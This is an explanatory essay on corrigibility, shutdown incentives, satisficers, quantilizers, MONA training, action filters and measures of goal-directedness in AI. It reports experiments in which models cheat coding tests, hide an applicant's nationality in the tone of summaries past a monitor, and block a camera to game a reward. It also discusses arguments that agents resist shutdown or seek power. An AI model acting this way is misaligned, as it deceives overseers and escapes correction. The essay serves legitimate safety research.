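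Suppose an agent values tomorrow's work at a fraction d of today's, the next day's at d², and so on. If nobody ever shuts it down, all its future work is worth d/(1 − d) days of work today. When d is 0.5, that is 1 day, so the agent would give up at most one day's work to keep a shutdown button from being pressed. When d is 0.99, it is 99 days. Long projects require a patient agent, with a high d, so the agents people most want for them would also lose the most from being shut down.

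The theorems don't prove that every useful agent will resist shutdown, because an agent may not meet all their conditions. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, even when one option comes with a small bonus. Someone who can't rank two careers, for example, still can't rank them if one pays a penny more. An agent that was merely indifferent would take the bonus, as a shopper who is indifferent between two apples takes the one that is a penny cheaper.

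An agent with this gap in its preferences would still compare outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Spending resources to protect itself from the button would leave it with less whether it ran until Wednesday or Friday, so it would have no reason to do so. It could still prefer a working website to a broken one on either day. Thornley's agent would not care how long it had to do its task, but it would care about the task itself, which Harms wants to avoid.

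### Harms's formula and its failure

To train an AI to care about its principals' control, developers need a way to measure that control. Harms proposed a formula for this but later found that it would reward an AI for ruining the world.

His formula gives the AI credit for how much difference a person's order makes. It has two parts, and the AI tries to make the first as large as possible compared with the second:

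- The first part measures how well things turn out, judged by the values behind the order.
- The second part, which the formula subtracts, measures how well things turn out by those same values when the order came from someone whose values might be different.

The flaw appears if the AI can tell what a person wants independently of what they order. Suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink 0 and a disaster −10. An AI that always serves what people order averages 1 on the first part and 0.5 on the second, for a score of 0.5.

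Another AI serves the order when it conflicts with what the person really wants, and causes a disaster when the two agree. In the first part of the formula, the order and the person's real taste are drawn separately, so they agree half the time and the average is (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. In the second part they always agree, so the average is −10. Subtracting the second average from the first gives this AI a score of −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5. It scores much higher than the obedient AI, even though it would usually cause a disaster, because people usually order what they want.

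Harms withdrew the formula. The easy fix is to drop its second part, but he worries that an AI without that part would gather power whenever an order was unclear, because most things people might want are easier to get with power. Harms had argued that corrigibility was a much simpler target than human values. His failure to write a correct formula for it is some evidence that it isn't as simple as he thought, though the error doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

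### Could training produce such an AI?

Developers may not need a formula for corrigibility. They could show an AI many examples of corrigible behaviour, place it in unfamiliar situations, and train it again whenever it resisted correction. Harms originally expected this to make an AI gradually more corrigible.

Harms has since become more pessimistic. Two AIs could behave almost identically and still differ greatly inside, so fixing the last small fault might require rebuilding almost the entire system. Developers might also run out of faults they could see. Harms compares them to an engineer who adjusts an engine until it stops making a worrying noise. The engineer can then test the car by driving it, but developers can't safely give a very capable AI real power to find out whether they fixed the problem or only hid it. He now thinks that gradual improvement would need a much better theory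 of how AI minds work.

Deference also conflicts with competence. Capable agents learn to protect their plans and equipment from interference, and they could learn to resist interference by their principals too. Harms regards this as perhaps the best argument against his proposal, but he knew of no experiment that had shown it. Jeremy Gillen, who debated him in *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that attempting the proposal would make superintelligent AI behave better on an early try.

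In *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, Doug Smith raises a related worry. He argues that an agent already has to judge its options against a goal, and that judging the goal itself uses the same ability. A good doctor, for example, sometimes tells a patient that the operation they came for isn't the one they need. Keeping a very capable AI from ever questioning its own aims might therefore mean preserving one blind spot while improving its other abilities. But noticing a bad goal is different from acting on that judgment. A doctor who questions a patient's goal still doesn't operate without consent, and Harms wants his AI to do much the same.

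Christiano has argued that training could make corrigibility stable if it rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* conjectures instead that AI systems will usually settle on fixed goals, and so will lack the uncertainty that made deferring worthwhile in the off-switch game. The paper concedes that this conjecture holds only where the training Christiano describes fails to carry over to new situations, and that no existing result shows which view is right.

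In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even Soares and Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grant that people could in theory build an AI "that only ever served as an extension of the user's will". They think it would be "delicate and difficult", partly because developers can push an AI in a general direction but can't set its temperament precisely. So the argument that hard tasks make AI act as if it wants things doesn't rule out an AI that wants only to obey. Whether developers could make one and know that they had succeeded is still in dispute.

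Experiments could help, but Harms told Wiblin in 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. Potham and Harms propose a set of tests but report no results. They would train models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be purely corrigible, have a principal tell each model how to treat members of the public, and then give it a conflicting order. A model that had really learned to defer would drop the earlier instructions. They would also test whether deference survived further training in other skills.

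The nearest published experiments test a different design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts with an ordinary goal and changes how the AI scores its actions. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could refuse all correction without penalty, and then receives that amount even when it accepts correction, so it gains nothing by avoiding correction. In small simulated grid worlds, the transformed goal produced corrigible behaviour, while standard methods did not.

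The paper also reports an experiment in which three language models wrote code that had to pass a set of tests. The models cheated about 90% of the time, getting the tests to pass in a way the designers did not intend, and a monitor caught nearly all the cheating. When the experimenters then told the models to pursue the transformed version of the goal, the models stopped trying to avoid being shut down for cheating. This is encouraging evidence that models can follow a description of corrigible behaviour, but because the goal was given in a prompt, it doesn't show that training can make corrigibility a goal of their own. The design also keeps the original task as a goal, so it doesn't test Harms's claim that deference has to be the only one.

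### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies that build the leading models have not adopted Harms's proposal, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to decide how much an AI should defer.

OpenAI's approach is closer to Herd's. The October 2025 Model Spec has a section called "No other objectives", which allows a model to pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and from the Spec. It rules out treating self-preservation or collecting resources as an end. The section also covers OpenAI's own interests, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The company's mission is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that mission on their own initiative.

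The October 2026 version puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models increasingly need to handle situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Faithfulness to intent is now the first of five values. The others are minimising harm, honesty, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, found them similar in philosophy. He welcomed a new section that tells models to actively support correction and shutdown, and to report any sign that oversight has failed.

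A model that followed the Spec would therefore have more than one aim. It would refuse some orders from users and weigh harm to people who had given it no instructions. Herd and Harms could reply that the Spec is itself an instruction from OpenAI, the highest principal. On that reading, the model is honest and careful because OpenAI told it to be, and would stop if OpenAI changed the document. Training might not produce that result, since a model trained to minimise harm could come to care about avoiding harm for its own sake. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report summarised in the Chinese news article *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026).

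Anthropic deliberately gives its Claude models values of their own. In the constitution it published in January 2026, the company considers training an AI to care only about conforming to some outside source, such as a person, an institution or a document. It acknowledges the attraction, because an AI without values of its own is less likely to undermine human control on the basis of those values. It then gives three reasons for not relying on conformity alone:

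- If the AI ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethical grounding to restrain it.
- Training for obedience and indifference could spread to other parts of the AI's character in harmful ways.
- An AI without values would be less like a human mind, and people have little experience of minds very unlike their own.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even when Claude thinks that undermining it would be ethical. Claude may object to an order and decline to help, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down.

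The approaches differ most clearly when a legitimate principal gives a bad order. Suppose the manager learns that the website is exposing customers' addresses, and tells the agent to keep it running and hide the problem. Harms's AI would warn her, make sure she understood, and then obey. An AI following Anthropic's constitution could refuse because of the harm to the customers, but would still let her switch it off and find another way to run the site.

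Harms considers this combination the dangerous one, because an AI that cares about the customers has a reason to stop the manager as well as to refuse her. Anthropic worries about what an AI like Harms's would do if its deference failed. Researchers could test both worries by training two copies of the same model, one only to defer and the other to defer and also care about people. They could then see which copy accepted correction more reliably in situations very different from its training, and which did less damage when it failed to accept it.

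## Designs that limit how hard an AI pursues a task

An agent whose goal is to keep a website online does little harm if it restarts the server after a crash, but it is dangerous if it seizes every computer it can reach in case the server crashes again. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI that pursues an ordinary goal only up to a limit.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose a theatre manager asks an AI to fill at least 900 of her 1,000 seats. A maximiser would keep working on the last 100, but a satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to fill 900. That plan might be to sell cheaper tickets, or to break into a rival theatre's computers and cancel its show. The threshold gives the AI no reason to prefer the cheaper tickets.

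A satisficer could also accept a plan to build a maximiser. Armstrong, who also argued that tools might recommend becoming agents, made this point in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score will do at least as well on average as one that sometimes settles for less, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So a satisficer with a plan that reaches its target could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the plan to the maximiser. This is less work if the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

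One reader gave an example in which a satisficer would have to rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round where she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. She would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for 10, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

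Other readers thought the problem was Armstrong's definition. His satisficer accepts any option whose average result meets its target, so with a target of 9 paperclips it would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101, because the average is 10. An AI that placed no value on paperclips after the ninth would refuse that gamble, but it would still maximise its chance of having nine. Even with nine paperclips in front of it, it might keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. Armstrong concluded that this second kind of satisficer is already a maximiser, while his own kind tends to become one.

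Telling the AI to stop when it reaches the target doesn't solve this, because whatever it built to get there may keep running.

Armstrong's argument shows that a threshold permits extreme plans, not that a satisficer would choose one. Most ways to fill 900 seats are ordinary, and an AI that took the first acceptable plan it found might never consider the rival's computers. Its safety would then depend on the order in which it searched and on whether the target was within reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule based on Simon's idea and shows that the search doesn't settle when the target is too high. An AI told to fill 1,200 seats in a 1,000-seat theatre would reject every ordinary plan and keep looking.

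### Picking at random from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. MIRI announced her paper in *New paper* (2015) and illustrated the problem with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's design, the quantilizer, starts with a range of actions people trust, each with a probability. For the theatre, these could be the plans that experienced managers would propose, weighted by how often they would propose them. The quantilizer ranks the plans by how many seats they are likely to fill and keeps the top fraction, q. It then picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

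This limits how much more likely the AI is to do something than the managers would be. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the limit as:

probability that the quantilizer picks an action ≤ its original probability / q

Suppose one manager in a thousand would propose breaking into the rival's computers, so the plan's original probability is 0.001. With q = 0.1, the AI picks this plan with probability at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. With q = 0.01, the limit rises to 0.1. The AI may well reach these limits, because the break-in would fill many seats and so rank near the top.

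A matching limit applies to harm. If the managers' plans do an average of $50 of damage that the ranking leaves out, the quantilizer's plans do at most $500 on average with q = 0.1, and $5,000 with q = 0.01. This limit holds only if the ranking's errors always make plans look better than they are. Carey shows that if the ranking can also leave out benefits of unlimited size, quantilizing provides no guarantee, and imitating people is safer.

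The limit also applies to building a maximiser if people rarely propose it. That condition may no longer hold, because quite a few theatre managers might now suggest handing ticket sales to an AI agent.

Making the AI safer in this way also makes it less capable. With q = 0.1, it does about as well as the best tenth of the managers' plans, and it can never pick a plan that no manager would propose. That might be enough for selling tickets, but not for the tasks that most concern Soares and Yudkowsky. If only one in a billion of the plans people would write could cure ageing, q would have to be around one in a billion for the AI to find such a plan reliably. The limit would then allow the AI to choose an equally rare disastrous plan with certainty.

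Long tasks weaken the limit further. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can be up to 1,000 times as likely as people to carry out a particular three-step sequence. Choosing a whole plan at once would avoid this, but Soares argued that nobody can write out the whole plan for a long project.

It is also unclear where the trusted actions would come from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this question after comparing quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A record of what managers have done is little guide to what one manager in a thousand would do, so the AI would need an accurate model of rare human behaviour. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who had proposed a related design, AI that avoids risky gambles, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

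Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. The system that maximised the stated reward exploited the difference every time. In a pinball game, for instance, it trapped the ball so that it bounced between two bumpers indefinitely, scoring points. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. So these experiments are better evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for quantilizing.

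Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that making agents optimise less strongly is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it hinders all their planning, harmful or not. It describes limiting how far ahead an AI is trained to look as more promising.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning normally credits early actions for rewards that arrive later. An AI can therefore learn to take early steps that make a later reward easier to get, even if nobody supervising it understands how those steps help. This is one kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

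*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind that removes this incentive. The AI's score for an action is the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards that arrive later never count toward the earlier action. The method resembles the suggestion, from the discussion of Soares's essay, that a person should rate each hour of a six-month project.

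In one of the experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. Suppose the rewards were as follows:

| | Rating of the tests | Later reward for passing them | Score for writing these tests in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
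| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the reward in the second step easy to get. MONA favours the thorough tests, even though the overseer saw only a small difference between the two kinds and didn't know about the trick.

The actual results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as checking only that an empty list gives zero, and then to write a program that always returned zero. The model trained with MONA received less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

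A second experiment had a language model summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed only the nationality.

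In the third experiment, an AI pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, so an AI that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

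These are small tasks built to make reward hacking possible, and the two with language models had only two steps each. MONA's success also depends on the overseer. In 2025, the podcaster Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why trivial tests didn't earn as much as thorough ones when both were correct. Lindner said that the language model rating the tests probably rated more comprehensive ones slightly higher, as a person would. He expects that the first step of a hidden trick will usually look odd to an overseer and so get a slightly lower rating. If it looked just as good, MONA would give the AI no reason to avoid it.

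Filan also raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who rates the first paragraph of a book has to imagine how the rest will turn out. If the overseer imagines it wrongly, or likes a book that is really propaganda for AI, they will reward the wrong plan even though the AI is trained to look only one step ahead.

Letting the overseer see what actually happens brings the problem back. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, the model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries. Letting training look more steps ahead had a similar effect in the box game. The longer horizon became necessary for good performance when the overseer was less accurate, so developers with poor supervision have a reason to use the setting that allows the trick.

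Good overseers may be hard to build. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the box game with one that had learned from examples. With the best version, the AI did no reward hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an AI that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, and that the training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment.

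MONA also has a drawback built into its design. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An AI trained on people's approval would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for AI whose strategies people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still catch and correct.

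The method changes what training rewards, but an AI may also pursue other things. A model could bring a goal from earlier training, or cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that just lists the expected answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models exploited badly specified rewards in text versions of simple safety tests before any reinforcement learning on those tests. Further training widened the gap between the visible score and the real aim. Removing the incentive to cheat would not by itself remove a habit the model already has.

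### Refusing certain actions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would limit which actions an AI is willing to take. In an essay replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he argues that an AI can be safe without sharing our long-term aims, as long as it rejects options such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. He accepts that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal to the extreme could leave a world that people would find worthless. Unlike Harms, who wants deference to be an AI's only goal, Carlsmith would let an AI work hard toward a distant result when someone asks for it.

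Carlsmith thinks these limits should work as filters. An honest person rules out lies, then chooses among the other things she could say for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest remark possible. She also doesn't lie today to avoid telling five lies next week. Similarly, the AI should check whether this action follows its instructions, rather than look for ways to follow the most instructions over its lifetime. It would then let its operators switch it off, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. This avoids one of the dangers that Herd saw in an AI devoted to obedience.

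A filter can also tolerate some error. Suppose training gives an AI what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty. The two concepts might still match in every situation the AI meets. Image classifiers recognise cats reliably enough to be useful, although they make some mistakes that no person would. Producing the most catlike image possible would require a much more exact idea of a cat, because any flaw in the idea would shape the image. Carlsmith thinks rejecting dangerous options is more like recognising cats.

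Carlsmith also questions Soares and Yudkowsky's argument that an ambitious AI would try to take over. They argue that an AI with many desires will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that the AI might still not try to seize them, because it objects to the methods or fears the consequences of failing. Their conclusion follows only if the AI has almost no reason not to take over, which seems unlikely for systems that are only moderately more capable than today's and have few dangerous options.

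Carlsmith discusses two main difficulties:

- An AI that works hard toward a result will tend to find whatever the rules fail to cover. Told not to lie in its advertisements, the theatre's AI might print the only kind sentence from a terrible review.
- The rules need the right weight. If breaking one costs the AI 50 points, it will break it to gain 60. But an AI with an absolute prohibition might refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of breaking the rule, so Carlsmith prefers a large but finite weight.

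*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that one way of limiting an AI's actions would work in an idealised case. An optimising policy makes most decisions, but trusted "mentor" policies take over whenever the expected future reward falls to a set floor. Roughly, if a short program can recognise a certain kind of catastrophe, the optimising policy will never be the first to cause it. But no program can always tell whether the floor has been reached, so a real system could only approximate the design.

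Carlsmith's comparison with classifying images of cats is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a capable agent, unlike an image, might search for ways past the rules meant to constrain it. He acknowledges that relying on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to reject power "seems extremely dangerous". He hopes that less powerful AI, with fewer chances to do harm, will follow instructions about as well as current models do and help people find a better approach.

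### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI can be both very capable and easily satisfied. Their case consists partly of arguments and partly of predictions.

One argument is that passivity conflicts with usefulness. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that when some AI models were a bit lazy, companies retrained them to push harder, and that it is hard to train an AI to do useful work without also training it to persevere. This is a good reason to expect an AI to persist within a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep going after the task is over. Carlsmith points out that companies may want AI to work toward results several years away, but have no obvious commercial reason to want one that tries to shape the whole future. AI with only short-term goals could also be useful for some jobs, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour.

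In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Soares and Yudkowsky give an everyday version of Armstrong's argument. They ask readers to imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do all their work. Laziness wouldn't stop that person from creating it, and might even be the reason they do. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium".

This objection applies to an AI that limits only its own effort, but not to one that rejects plans with large effects, whoever carries them out, or one that refuses to create unsupervised agents. It also assumes that building the servant is easier than doing the job, which is hardly true of moving a website. And a lazy AI would have to make sure that the new AI did what it wanted, which is the same problem human developers face. A sufficiently capable AI might solve that problem with little effort,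 so this last reply gets weaker as AI becomes more capable.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* adds that human laziness may reflect a lack of easy opportunities. People who claim to have no great ambitions might still accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. This example shows that people want more than they work for. It is less informative about an AI trained to care only about its current task, because such an AI might not want anything else.

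The rest of that essay is mostly prediction, as Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge. They guess that companies won't pay to train an AI not to try too hard. They predict that even if a huge international project did, it would get only "a surface patch", which would wear off as developers pushed the AI to become capable of something like curing cancer. They also doubt that training would reliably produce a deeper fix that lasted while the AI changed itself and kept it from wanting to build an AI that wasn't lazy.

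Their main reason is that a mind can plan more simply and stably by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but name no particular results. Armstrong's satisficer fits the pattern, as does the failure of Soares and his colleagues to design an agent that would accept shutdown. Those are problems with theoretical designs, though, and don't show what training will produce.

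A rule for stopping can be simple, as a thermostat's is. But a thermostat can't build a second heater or rewrite its own settings, and a rule that covered everything a very capable AI could build or change would be much longer. The prediction is therefore most plausible for AI that can redesign itself.

MONA and Carlsmith's filters allow an AI to work as hard as it can at a task. Under MONA, it would still gain nothing in training from a trick its overseer didn't understand, and with Carlsmith's filters it could still refuse to deceive anyone. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably expect these limits to wear off too. Developers could test this by training a current model to respect such a limit, then training it intensively on difficult tasks that never mention the limit, and checking whether the model still respects it.

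## Can goal-directedness be measured?

To find out whether an AI has become more persistent, or whether a limit on it has worn off, researchers need a way to measure how strongly its behaviour is directed toward an outcome. They have proposed several measures since 2018. Each has to deal with the objection that any behaviour, however aimless, fits some goal perfectly, which seems to make the project hopeless.

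### Every behaviour maximises something

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better ones), and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So knowing that a system maximises a utility function doesn't show whether it has a goal.

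The premise about utility functions is easy to prove. Suppose a robot twitches at random because its motors are connected to a random number generator. We can define a utility function that awards a point for each movement the robot actually makes and nothing for any other movement, so the robot always gets the maximum score. If the robot breaks down, the function can award points for that too. The same method works for rocks and chess programs, so it doesn't help anyone predict what a system will do next. It also gives the robot no reason to behave as Omohundro predicted, since a robot that moves at random won't gather resources to increase its score.

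*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to rule out the trick. One is to consider only goals about things other than the system's own actions, such as where it ends up. The other is to penalise complicated goals. "Win at chess" is a short goal, whereas the robot's utility function would have to list every twitch.

Both restrictions have drawbacks. Carlsmith's honest AI refuses to lie whatever the result, and a measure based only on results could miss this refusal entirely. A complexity penalty depends on the language the observer uses to describe the goals, because a goal that takes one word in one language may take a page in another.

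### What the coherence theorems add

Shah was answering an argument that starts from theorems about consistent choice. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that an agent's preferences among gambles follow a few rules. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the agent follows all the rules, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that it always prefers the gamble with the higher average.

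The usual defence of this rule is that breaking it costs money. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay a penny for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get an apple back. Some people argued from this that a very capable AI would not let anyone exploit it this way, so it would maximise a utility function, and that such maximisers are dangerous.

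The theorem shows how to summarise preferences in numbers, but it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, the fruit trader may simply enjoy trading and may most want the history with three swaps. To conclude that a capable AI will seek resources or resist shutdown, one also has to assume that it cares about results in the world.

A defender of the original argument replied that training would supply this assumption. Developers who score an AI on its results will mark down one that wastes energy going round in circles, so such preferences won't last. This is reasonable, but it is an argument about training, much like Soares and Yudkowsky's, and the theorem adds little to it.

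*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also defends a weaker link. According to the website summary by its publisher, the research group AI Impacts (2021), behaviour that the arguments permit "may still be discouraged by them". On this view, coherence is a pressure toward pursuing outcomes consistently, and experiments must determine how strong that pressure is in any real system.

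The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem also assumes that the agent can rank any two options. Thornley proposes agents designed to violate this assumption by having no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. *The Veto Variable* argues that AI with settled goals has a reason to weaken human control, but accepts that its argument does not cover such agents.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The observer compares two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A device explanation is a table of responses, such as turning right whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best next step toward it. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light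 of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over all the explanations of that kind that the observer was prepared to consider, so inventing an explanation after seeing the behaviour does not favour either kind. A perfect fit adds little to the average if it is one of trillions of possibilities. The experiments had four possible goals and about 280 trillion possible tables of fixed responses.

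Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Their figures imply the following odds:

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
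| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is harder to reach by accident. Most tests of AI agents would rank the two trips the other way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of such tests, gives a common navigation score that divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken. The clumsy trip would score 36/66, or 0.55, and a perfect one would score 1. That score measures how well a system does a job rather than whether it has the goal.

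A system can also count as an agent without planning anything. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the board position. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing its goal takes only a few words. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are short.

In another trial the triangle moved toward the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. An observer who considered only fixed goals would have called it a device. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation was clearly favoured. Allowing for such changes suits an AI that switches tasks when its instructions change, but it also means that a system can score as an agent without having a lasting goal.

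### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow perfectly. They proposed instead that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that knows its customers have become more sensitive to price will change what it charges, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

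Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.3. An experimenter can change the setup and give the mouse time to learn about the change. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that switches sides in both cases is choosing for the sake of the cheese. A mouse that has only learned to follow the cheese's position would switch in just the first case.

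A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. They treat most AI trained by trial and error in the same way. The finished program can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining would produce a different program, so they count the training process as the agent.

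That verdict fits the game-playing programs of the time better than it fits current AI agents. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, but its scaffold feeds the result of each command back to it. If a copying command started deleting files, the model could detect the change and stop using that command, and would then pass the test without retraining.

MacDermott worked on both papers, and in the later one he and his colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that answer can depend on how the researcher draws the diagram. The same mouse counts as an agent if the researcher labels certain variables as the rules of the situation, but not if the researcher leaves them unlabelled.

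### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of how goal-directed a system is. Suppose an experimenter puts cheese to an animal's left in half of the trials and to its right in the other half, always where the animal can see it. The animal goes to the cheese in 90% of trials. The measure captures how much it helps, in predicting the animal's choices, to suppose that it is after the cheese.

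An observer who knew nothing would give each side a probability of 50%. The rival prediction has to allow for mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues imagine a range of cheese-seekers, each succeeding at a different rate and otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. They pick the one that best predicts the real animal, which in this case is the one that succeeds 90% of the time. The score is the average gain over guessing, measured here in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin:

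0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per choice

An animal that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for an animal that succeeds 80% of the time, but they use natural logarithms, and the score in bits is 0.28. An animal that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would score 0.53, the same as one that reached it 90% of the time, because such regular failure is just as unlikely to be an accident.

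Now add a device that always turns left. Its score depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese:

| | Cheese on the left half the time | Cheese on the left 90% of the time | Cheese always on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal that always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal that goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Device that always turns left | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |

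If the cheese never moves, the device looks like a perfect cheese-seeker. Even when the cheese is on the right in one trial out of ten, the device scores the same as the imperfect animal. The experimenter can tell them apart by putting the cheese on the right more often, since the animal will usually follow it and the device never will. The formula measures how well a goal explains behaviour under the test conditions, so a good test has to include conditions in which rival explanations predict different behaviour.

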